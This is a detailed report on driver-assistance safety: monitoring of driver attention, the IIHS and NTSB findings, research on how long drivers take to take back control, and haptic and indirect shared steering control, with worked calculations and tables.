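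The study had only 14 drivers, so its percentages are rough, and it did not measure whether anyone missed a hazard. Mueller also points out that escalating reminders clearly change what drivers do. But drivers learn to do whatever stops the reminder. With a torque sensor they nudge the wheel, and with Ford's timer they could easily learn to give just a quick glance.

### The IIHS ratings

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

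To test the monitoring, engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In hands-free systems they also held a foam block the size of a phone. No system detected everything it should have. The other criteria cover what happens next:

- Within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, the car should start two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light.
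- Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or begin to slow down.
- Within 35 seconds, it should be slowing down in any case. It should also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems gave fewer than two kinds of alert in the first 15 seconds. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the emergency criteria, and three systems took no emergency action.

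Ford's result shows that a system's rating depends heavily on what the test includes. The NTSB says that IIHS rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, and it met every criterion for reminders, but its overall rating was poor. One failure was that it did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else, which is close to what probably happened in Philadelphia. The reminder tests seem to have missed the problem in San Antonio. IIHS describes a test driver who deliberately looks away and keeps looking away, so a system can pass even if its timer resets at every short glance back at the road.

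IIHS also rates whether a system keeps the driver involved, for example by leaving lane changes to the driver. The ratings apply to the software tested, which for Tesla predated a December 2023 recall meant to improve its checks on the driver's attention.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

A car needs a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head to get Euro NCAP's top safety rating, though Euro NCAP's limits are not law. EU law separately requires a system that follows the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether the driver or the automation is steering. This requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026.

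UN Regulation 171, the international rule for approving supervised systems that both steer and control speed, requires these systems to monitor the driver's engagement. In April 2026, the Dutch regulator used it to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can also change lanes and obey traffic lights. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that the approval took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements, and that drivers must pass a quiz before switching the system on. Five more EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot check how well the monitoring performed.

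The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The closest equivalent is NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for designers of in-car devices, which recommend that no single glance away from the road last more than two seconds. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen were all shorter than that.

In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a standard together. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest and that it could write one alone, but so far it has only done research. The NTSB made six new recommendations in 2026:

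- NHTSA should require monitoring systems in Level 2 cars that count repeated short glances, tell the road from a phone held in front of it, and give alerts early enough to keep looks away short.
- Ford should make the same changes in its new cars.
- Ford should also keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that suit what the whole system can handle.
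- NHTSA should require cars to record what the automation and the monitoring system were doing before a crash.
- NHTSA should require cars to notify the manufacturer of a crash automatically.

The NTSB can't enforce any of this. In letters sent on 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked all three organisations to reply within 90 days.

### Drivers asleep in Teslas

On 9 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. NBC News had found 43 videos of such drivers in moving cars, 17 of them from that year. According to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, Krishnamoorthi asked five questions, including whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. He set a deadline of 30 September.

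Tesla says its systems "require active driver supervision and are not autonomous driving systems", and that drivers must be "fully attentive" with their hands on the wheel. The car checks the driver's eyes, head movement and steering input. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that neither Tesla nor the two government bodies immediately responded to a request for comment on the letter.

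Popa reports that owners get round the checks with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves propped in front of the camera. Sunglasses could plausibly work because the software has to rely more on head position when the camera cannot pick out the eyes, and a driver asleep against the headrest may be facing straight ahead.

The letter also objects to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. Krishnamoorthi called this "a fundamentally different safety question" from whether the camera works. He has a point, since drowsy drivers are poor supervisors. As Tesla could argue, they may be safer with the automation on for the next few minutes, but encouraging them to use it also gives them a reason not to pull over.

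The videos show people who appear to sleep through the checks, but not how often this happens. Some may be staged, and nobody knows how many trips to compare them with. Citations and charges provide some firmer evidence. Popa mentions 13 citations issued to drivers in California, and Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* that Ottawa police charged a Model Y driver in November who had closed eyes and no hands on the wheel.

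One owner who admitted to sleeping at the wheel told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." This is another case of Bainbridge's irony, in which more reliable automation produces a less reliable supervisor. Attitudes also seem to vary with the make of car. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers.

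### Looking and understanding

Even a camera that nobody could fool would measure only where the driver is looking. A driver can look straight at a stopped car while thinking about work, or recognise it and wait for the automation to brake. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who waited in this way, and any gaze-based system would have classed them as attentive.

In manual driving, drivers constantly make small steering corrections and ease off the accelerator when something looks wrong. These actions give the car evidence that they are taking in the road. Partial automation removes most of that evidence. On a clear motorway, a driver who is following everything and one who is daydreaming may both sit still with their eyes ahead.

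For this reason the NTSB considers monitoring only part of the solution, and prefers designs that give the driver something to do. It cites work by Fuchs and colleagues on cars in which the driver can easily steer along with the automation. These cars hold the middle of the lane less precisely, and feeling this discourages the driver from leaving everything to the automation. The benefit disappears if the driver is allowed to let go of the wheel.

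## How a driver takes back control, and how long it takes

An alert may get a driver to look up, but they still have to work out what is wrong, act on it and steady the car. How long this takes depends on what the driver was doing, whether the car signalled for them to take over, and what they expected the automation to do.

### The steps of a takeover

A driver whose car is approaching a stopped vehicle with the automation on goes through roughly these steps:

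1. They notice that something has changed, for example because an alarm sounds or the car in front swerves.
2. They look at the road, if they were looking elsewhere.
3. They work out that the vehicle ahead is stationary and that their own car is not slowing down.
4. They decide whether to brake, steer round it or do both.
5. They move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake pedal.
6. They brake or steer, and then steady the car.

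The steps can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is ahead. Researchers also differ on which step completes a takeover. Some choose the moment the driver touches the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), who reviewed 100 articles on Level 3 driving in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, instead choose the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. One reason for their choice is that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex, so a driver can be holding the wheel before understanding why they need it.

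### Requested, chosen and forced takeovers

Level 3 takeovers normally start with a request, so researchers can measure the driver's response time from that point. A Level 2 car may also issue a request, for instance when it loses the lane markings, but it does not do so reliably.

Level 2 drivers often take over on their own initiative, because they want to leave the motorway or dislike what the car is doing. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, based on interviews with users of partial automation, quotes a Tesla driver whose car braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear interstate: "for the next month or so I didn't use it at all". Response times are hard to measure for these takeovers because the car makes no request, and there is often no single moment at which the driver should have acted.

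When a silent failure forces a takeover, the takeover time effectively starts when the hazard becomes visible, whether or not the driver notices it. Such takeovers occur mainly at Level 2, since a Level 3 driver does not have to watch the road.

Takeover times from Level 3 experiments don't apply directly to Level 2. A Level 2 driver should already be looking at the road, which saves time. But if the car issues no takeover request, the driver also has to realise that the automation is not going to act, which can take longer than looking up from a book.

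### What each second costs

A car travelling at 31 metres per second (70 mph) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop. This distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 31² / (2 × 7) ≈ 69 metres. The car travels another 31 metres for each second before the driver brakes, so a driver who starts braking after 2.5 seconds needs about 150 metres in all.

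The table shows what happens if a stopped car comes into view 150 metres ahead and the driver brakes without steering.

| Braking starts after | Distance travelled before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 47 m | 115 m | Stops 35 m short |
| 2.5 s | 78 m | 146 m | Stops 4 m short |
| 3 s | 93 m | 162 m | Hits at 29 mph |
| 4 s | 124 m | 193 m | Hits at 55 mph |
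| 5 s | 155 m | 224 m | Hits at 70 mph, before braking |

If a driver starts braking after 3 seconds instead of 2.5, a narrow escape becomes a 29 mph collision. A braking car loses more speed in each metre as it slows down, so a car that needs another 12 metres to stop is still doing 29 mph. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford was doing 72 mph and the stopped car was visible from 160 metres at best, so a driver braking at this rate would have had to start within about 2.7 seconds to stop in time.

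### Measured times after a request

Drivers who are in no hurry can take far longer than that. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people use a simulated car that steered itself and controlled its own speed. They either monitored the car or read a newspaper, and took over when prompted. No danger was imminent, so the results are closest to a planned Level 3 handover, such as one before a motorway exit. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the simulated speed was 70 mph, and participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

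The largest comparison of such experiments is Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies of Level 2 automation and above. Liang and colleagues report that the studies' mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest seems to come from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had little reason to rush.

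Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. Using a handheld device or doing a visual task slowed them down. They took over sooner when they could hear or feel the request than when it was purely visual or there was no request. Age had no consistent effect.

The meta-analysis includes Level 2 but is a poor guide to most Level 2 cars, because it excluded experiments that required participants to keep a hand on the wheel, as most of these cars do. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where participants are probably more prepared for trouble than drivers on the road.

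Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers given 3 seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took 3.04 seconds. Takeover times therefore depend on both how soon drivers can act and how soon they think they need to. A driver who responds slowly when given plenty of time may respond faster in an emergency.

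Level 3 designers must decide how much warning to give. Zhang and colleagues describe one early review in which less than 7 seconds was considered too short for a fully distracted driver, and another in which 10 seconds was judged adequate. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse if the warning comes much too early. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin, although this would require a good prediction.

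A car could also notify the driver before it requests a takeover. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?* Their 39 participants played a mobile game in a simulated Level 3 car until it asked them to take over. A notice 30 seconds before the takeover shortened their takeover times.

### Pedestrians and crashed cars

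The type of hazard can matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues tested this in *When Context Dominates* (July 2026) by putting 38 drivers, with an average age of 28, in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. A voice asked them to take over when either a pedestrian walked into the road or a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked a lane. Before the request, the drivers had been having a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. Each driver experienced all six combinations of hazard and prior activity.

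With no other task, drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less to deal with the vehicle (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.9). Neither the conversation nor the memory task made a significant difference. These times run from the driver's first input until the driver has stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. Unlike reaction times, they leave out noticing and understanding the hazard, the steps that a distracting task is most likely to slow down. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since a driver may sensibly wait to see which way a pedestrian will walk.

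Participants rated the drives with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task, and during them showed fewer of the brief skin responses associated with arousal. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation with nothing else to do may be demanding in itself. Drivers may also have neglected the memory task to watch the road. Either way, a driver who has no other task is not necessarily relaxed and ready to take over. But the car always signalled when the driver had to take over, so the results don't show how well these drivers would have noticed a failure that came without a warning.

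### Why an average misleads

If a car gives drivers only the average time needed to take back control, many will not have enough. Liang and colleagues report that in a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, younger drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times followed a lognormal curve, a common choice for data of this shape, about four in ten drivers would need more than the average. One in twenty would need more than 7 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 9.6. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 7 seconds instead of 3.61 travels about 105 metres further before taking over.

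The lognormal curve is an assumption, but it fits what researchers have found. Its mean is 12% higher than its median, the same difference Zhang and colleagues found across the 14 studies that reported both. They also found that times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. A distraction that slows the average driver by a second may therefore slow the slowest drivers by several seconds.

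Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the meta-analysis, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. An average can also leave out the worst cases, because a driver who crashes without touching the controls has no takeover time.

### Drivers who watched their car hit an obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car for 30 minutes before it approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. Of these drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

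For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used a Volvo XC90 that a safety driver controlled from the back seat to imitate highly reliable automation. It followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told participants that they might have to intervene, for example if there was an object in the lane. Participants were reminded to watch the road, and 30 of the 76 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

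After half an hour, the car in front swerved, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. Participants could also see the obstacle briefly from the top of a rise, 11 seconds before they reached it. The Volvo gave no warning and did not slow down. At 70 km/h, a driver had about three seconds to steer round the obstacle, or about 1.7 seconds to start braking at 7 metres per second squared to stop in time.

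Requiring participants to hold the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). Participants with the hands-on rule didn't steer any earlier either. All but one of the 76 looked at the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered and none braked.

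According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act, because they thought the car would. The drivers' answers to follow-up questions support this explanation. Of the 21 who crashed, 95% said they had expected the automation to respond, and all reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. None of the 30 participants with low or medium trust crashed.

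Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how expecting the automation to brake could delay a driver's response. In manual driving, people brake when a vehicle ahead looms faster than they expect. Drivers who expect the automation to brake will tolerate more looming before stepping in. Pipkorn and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which drivers whose adaptive cruise control had failed without warning braked later for a slowing car than drivers with plain cruise control.

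Expectation may be only part of the explanation. Participants already knew whether they had crashed when they rated their trust, which may have affected their ratings. About 70% of those who crashed had also paid relatively little attention to the road during the previous half-hour, so they may have been looking at the obstacle at the end without having followed how the situation developed. Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the rubbish bag (8 of 30, against 13 of 46), so drivers deciding that the bag was safe to hit would not explain the results.

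The study is strong evidence that looking ahead and holding the wheel are not enough to guarantee a response. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from holding the wheel, and it may help more when a car drifts sideways. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers corrected a silent lane drift more successfully if the car had made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road.

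### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) analyzes 16,446 clips of real Level 2 takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 car models, mostly in North America. Each clip covers ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. About two-thirds of the clips involve the carmaker's own system, and the rest involve openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

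Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which drivers were about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, which left 6,206 cases of ordinary lane keeping or following. When drivers braked or steered, 65.6% began before the automation switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds and partly reflects how each car's software responds to the pedal and wheel. Even so, the moment of switching off does not mark when the driver began to respond.

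The danger often grew after the driver had taken over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after this point than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. This figure doesn't measure reaction time, because the recordings don't show when each driver first noticed the problem.

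Some of this worsening comes from the way time to collision is calculated. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes at a rate of *sb*/*c*² − 1. It rises only when *b* is greater than *c*²/*s*, which is 2.5 metres per second squared here. A driver who brakes at 2 metres per second squared will still avoid the other car, but the time to collision will fall at first, so the 78.5% doesn't mean that most drivers took over badly.

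But some of the takeovers were close calls. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases chosen for their small safety margins, hard braking or abrupt movements. In 323, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40% of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In 97, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the logged data, appeared in them late or didn't match them. This resembles a silent failure, though the recordings can't show which part of the system was at fault.

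Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing on another vehicle faster than a model of human braking predicted. This is consistent with Pipkorn and colleagues' account, in which drivers act once an approach differs enough from what they expect. But the data come from people who recorded their own driving and intervened, so they can't show how many hazards drivers missed or what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

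### Steadying the car

A driver can respond quickly but poorly, for example by swerving too hard or braking in front of a lorry. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes takeover time from takeover quality. Measures of quality include the shortest time to collision, the strongest acceleration and how far the car strays from an ideal path.

Steadying the car can take much longer than the first turn of the wheel. Li, Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers need about 40 seconds to regain stable steering after automated driving. At 70 mph, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. They also cite an experiment in which the car's position in the lane did not settle for the first ten seconds, even though the drivers had not been distracted. Both figures concern Level 3-type handovers.

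One reason is that drivers normally look where they want to go, and their hands follow with small steering corrections. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that automated steering breaks this link, because the driver's gaze no longer controls the car's path. It describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle swung further to the side and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along. Some designs try to preserve the link by keeping the driver steering along with the automation, or by returning control gradually.

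## How the driver and the automation can steer together

One way to avoid a sudden takeover is for the driver and the automation to share control of the steering instead of handing it back and forth. The driver can then correct the car's path without switching the automation off.

The same automation can work with either shared or traded control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares the two in a simulator experiment. In the traded version, a driver who applies more than 0.2 newton metres (Nm) of torque to the wheel, roughly what a small apple hanging from the side of the rim would produce, gets full control of the steering. The automation starts to regain control only after the driver's torque has stayed below that level for more than a second. In the shared version, the driver and the automation can apply torque at the same time, and the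 wheel responds to their combined torque.

Engineers build shared steering in two main ways. In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, so the driver feels the motor's pull. In indirect shared control, a computer combines the driver's steering input with its own and sends the result to the road wheels.

### Haptic shared control

In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) define the method as one in which the human and the automation both exert forces on a control, such as a steering wheel, and the position of that control directly determines what the vehicle does. The steering wheel therefore always shows the driver how far the car is steering.

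The simplest version works like a spring. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, built one in a simulator. Their software aimed for a point on the centre line about 10 metres ahead and calculated the wheel angle needed to head towards it. A motor then pulled the wheel towards that angle with a torque of

*τ* = *k*(*θ*target − *θ*actual)

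where *τ* is the torque, *θ* is the wheel angle and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. Griffiths and Gillespie set the stiffness to 1.2 Nm per radian (a radian is about 57 degrees).

Suppose a rubbish bag is lying in the lane and the sensors have missed it. The automation's target is straight ahead, but the driver wants to turn the wheel by 20 degrees. The table shows how stiffness affects the driver's ability to do this. It assumes a wheel 38 centimetres across and ignores the wheel's own tendency to return to the centre.

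| Stiffness (Nm per radian) | Torque to hold the wheel 20° off target | Force at the rim | How far a torque of 0.5 Nm turns the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.42 Nm | 2.2 newtons | 24° |
| 6 | 2.1 Nm | 11 newtons | 5° |
| 30 | 10.5 Nm | 55 newtons | 1° |

At the lowest stiffness, the driver can overrule the motor with a finger or two. At the highest, the driver needs as much force as lifting 5.6 kilograms, and may not overrule the motor in time. Stiffness therefore sets the automation's authority, and Abbink and colleagues call it the "level of haptic authority". The driver steers alone when there is no stiffness, and the automation steers alone when the stiffness is too high for anyone to overpower. Griffiths and Gillespie also capped the torque at 0.82 Nm, so the motor pulled no harder beyond 39 degrees from the target.

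The driver's arms matter too. People resist an unwanted push by tensing opposing muscles, which makes their arms stiffer. If the arms also behave like a spring, the wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

*θ* = (*k*D·*θ*D + *k*A·*θ*A) / (*k*D + *k*A)

If the driver's arms have a stiffness of 3 and the motor has a stiffness of 1.2, the wheel turns 14 of the 20 degrees that the driver wants. If the driver tenses their arms to a stiffness of 12, it turns 18 degrees. Drivers can therefore gain authority by holding the wheel more firmly, without having to find a button.

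### Better lane keeping, but more missed obstacles

Griffiths and Gillespie tested their spring with 11 people driving at a constant 15 mph. Participants had to follow the centre line of a winding road but steer round 30 obstacles on it. The software could not detect the obstacles, so its target path ran through all of them.

With the guidance on, participants followed the line between obstacles with 30% less error. But they hit about nine of the 330 obstacles (2.8%), compared with about two (0.57%) without guidance.

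The researchers then blanked the screen except for one-second glimpses, which participants requested by pressing a key. With guidance, participants asked for 29% fewer glimpses but hit 6.4% of the obstacles, compared with 1.8% without it. In another pair of drives, participants also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had played a tone. They responded 18 milliseconds faster with guidance, and the difference in collisions was not statistically significant.

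The guidance seems to have freed some attention, but it also made obstacles harder to avoid, even though the motor was easy to overpower. The test was severe because the automation was wrong about every obstacle. But guidance can reduce collisions. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which, with 1.4 seconds left before contact, drivers hit 15.2% of obstacles with haptic shared control and 21.2% without it.

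### When the guidance stops

Drivers who have got used to a guiding pull on the steering wheel may steer badly when it stops. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a simulator experiment that also tested this. In it, 32 participants drove a single-lane road at 100 km/h several times with different kinds of guidance. Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning 41 metres before a bend.

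| Guidance | Average distance from lane centre | Average torque from the driver | Furthest from centre in an earlier, identical bend | Furthest from centre after the guidance stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | 0.64 Nm | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when the car was about to stray more than 0.5 m | 0.21 m | 0.67 Nm | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Continuous | 0.16 m | 0.85 Nm | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 0.14 m | 0.93 Nm | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

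Continuous guidance kept participants closer to the centre of the lane while it was on, but they strayed further when it stopped. After the shutdown, the difference from driving without guidance was statistically significant only for the strong version. Even then, an average participant in a car 1.8 metres wide would have stayed inside the 3.6-metre lane, and the effect soon wore off. Participants also knew that the guidance might fail, which drivers on a real road could easily forget.

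Guidance that acted only when the car was about to stray caused no such problem, because participants steered by themselves nearly all the time. But they found it less pleasant than the ordinary continuous guidance, and its cutting in and out annoyed some of them.

Participants applied more torque with continuous guidance than without it, a sign that they were sometimes pulling against the motor. With the strong version, some resisted and others almost let go. If they had let go completely, the car would have stayed an average of 0.16 metres from the centre, closer than participants kept it by themselves. Guidance this strong is nearly the same as lane centring and gives the driver little reason to keep steering.

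A driver who has been steering lightly may cope better with a failure of the automation than one who has only been watching. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the sensors failed just before a curve. Participants using haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone using full automation left the road.

### Indirect shared control

Indirect shared control needs a steer-by-wire car, in which the steering wheel sends an electronic signal instead of turning the road wheels mechanically. In the design that Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, propose, a computer reads the driver's wheel angle, *u*D, and calculates its own preferred angle, *u*A. It then steers the car by a weighted average of the two:

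*u* = *λ*D·*u*D + *λ*A·*u*A, where *λ*D + *λ*A = 1

Suppose the driver turns the wheel 20 degrees to avoid the rubbish bag while the automation would go straight. If the driver's weight is 0.3, the car steers as if the wheel had turned 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6 degrees. To get the full 20 degrees, the driver would have to turn the wheel 67 degrees. With a weight of 0.7, they would have to turn it only 29 degrees.

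Gripping the wheel harder does not change these weights. Marcano and colleagues point out that a driver who pushes hard enough can override the automation when the steering wheel is mechanically connected to the road wheels, whereas a steer-by-wire system can let the automation override the driver.

Li and colleagues also model how a driver would respond to the blend. Their driver wants the car to follow a certain path but does not want to turn the wheel more than necessary. For a single moment, a simplified version of this driver's cost function is

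*J* = *q*(*u* − *r*)² + *ρ*·*u*D²

where *r* is the steering angle that the driver wants the car to have, *q* is how much they mind missing it and *ρ* is how much they mind the effort. (The full model adds up such costs over the next second.) Substituting the blend for *u* and finding the lowest cost gives the driver's best input:

*u*D = *qλ*D(*r* − *λ*A·*u*A) / (*qλ*D² + *ρ*)

If the driver's weight is zero, the best input is also zero, because turning the wheel would take effort and change nothing. A driver who understands the arrangement therefore has no reason to steer.

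Drivers may also give up before their weight reaches zero. In an example with *q* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.1, the driver wants a steering angle of 20 degrees and the automation's target is zero. With a weight of 0.7, the driver turns the wheel 24 degrees, and with 0.3 they compensate by turning it 32. With a weight of 0.1, they turn it only 18 degrees because turning it further isn't worth the effort, and the car steers by less than 2 degrees.

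This reasoning depends on drivers knowing how much weight their steering input carries. A driver who doesn't know might turn the wheel hard to avoid an obstacle and learn that the input carries little weight only when the car fails to respond.

In simulations at 72 km/h, giving the automation more weight made the car follow the path more accurately with less effort from the driver, provided both wanted the same path. When the automation failed to detect an obstacle, giving it more weight made the obstacle harder to avoid. Li and colleagues therefore let the software change the weights during a trip. The simulated driver was a mathematical model, so the results do not show how well real people would learn to steer with this blend of control.

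Some designs add the two inputs together. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) applies this approach to speed control. If the driver accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the automation contributes −0.4, the car accelerates at 0.6. The driver's input always counts in full, but the automation could still cancel it by contributing −1. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a version that limits the automation's contribution. In simulations using recorded traffic, this version changed lanes earlier than a Level 2 system but was slightly less stable.

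### What the driver can feel

The direction of a haptic wheel's pull shows the driver which way the automation is steering, and the force of the pull shows how strongly the two disagree. With indirect control, the driver may notice the car turning more or less than expected but cannot tell why from the wheel.

Abbink and colleagues criticise mixed inputs, arguing that a person who cannot tell what the automation is contributing will struggle to know when and how to disagree. The vehicle's response to the controls also changes over time, which may weaken the person's sense of how it handles. Li and colleagues see an advantage in removing the physical contact, because some drivers find a motor pulling against them uncomfortable.

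### When the two want different paths

Participants in haptic experiments have complained of "fighting" the system. The torque that the driver and the automation apply against each other is called conflict torque. It can occur even when both are steering to stay in the lane, for example if the driver cuts a bend and the automation keeps to the middle.

*Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (Wada, 2019) describes a way to measure who is leading. The method multiplies each partner's torque by the car's sideways speed and averages the result over a short period. Suppose the car is moving left at 0.5 metres per second while the driver applies 2 Nm to the left and the motor 0.8 Nm to the right. The driver scores +1.0 and the automation −0.4, so the driver is leading and the automation is resisting. If both scores are positive, the driver is leading and the two agree.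 If only the automation's score is positive, the automation is leading, but it is hard to tell from the scores whether the driver is resisting or going along.

A spring that pulls towards the middle of one lane resists a driver moving to the next. A weaker spring resists less but also gives less help. The car could switch the guidance off when the driver indicates, but drivers sometimes forget to. Abbink and colleagues describe a third solution, by Tsoi and colleagues, in which the software changes its target lane if the driver pushes hard enough and the surroundings allow it. To the driver, this feels like pushing the car over a small hill, which is less steep with the indicator on. According to *Buzz Buzz*, drivers had to apply more torque at the start of the lane change but kept their lane better than in manual driving, and felt comfortable and in control.

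A sudden obstacle is harder to handle because the automation may not be able to determine which way the driver wants to go round it. Della Penna and colleagues tested a steering wheel that became less stiff around the angle that would take the car into the obstacle. This made it easier to steer away in either direction, and the motor then helped the driver follow their chosen path. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers using this wheel in a simulator crashed less often than in manual driving and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner.

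Better guidance can also prevent conflicts. In another simulator experiment, a controller that accounted for how drivers intended to enter a curve reduced conflicts by a factor of 2.3 and their torque by a factor of 3.2.

### The IIHS survey of 1,260 owners

Some cars on sale already let the driver steer a little without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 people who owned such cars or rival models and regularly used the automation. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise keep helping when the driver moves the car within its lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car when the driver steers. Tesla drivers then have to switch the system back on, while Super Cruise can resume by itself once the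 driver returns to the middle of the lane and stops steering.

The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's point of view, with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In the others, the car overtook a pickup towing a trailer, which either stayed close to the lane line or had been weaving in and out of its lane. The owners then said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

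| Situation | Owners of cooperative systems, compared with other owners |
|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side; similar answers about their hands |
| Steady pickup and trailer | 26% more likely to steer; 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |
| Weaving pickup and trailer | 29% more likely to steer; 48% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |

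These are relative differences. For example, if 50% of the other owners would keep their hands off the wheel, "40% less likely" would mean that 30% of owners with cooperative systems would do so.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may be less willing to step in if doing so switches the system off, because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". But most owners thought their system would keep helping, whether or not it did. So if the design affects their behaviour, it is probably more through habit than conscious knowledge of how the system works.

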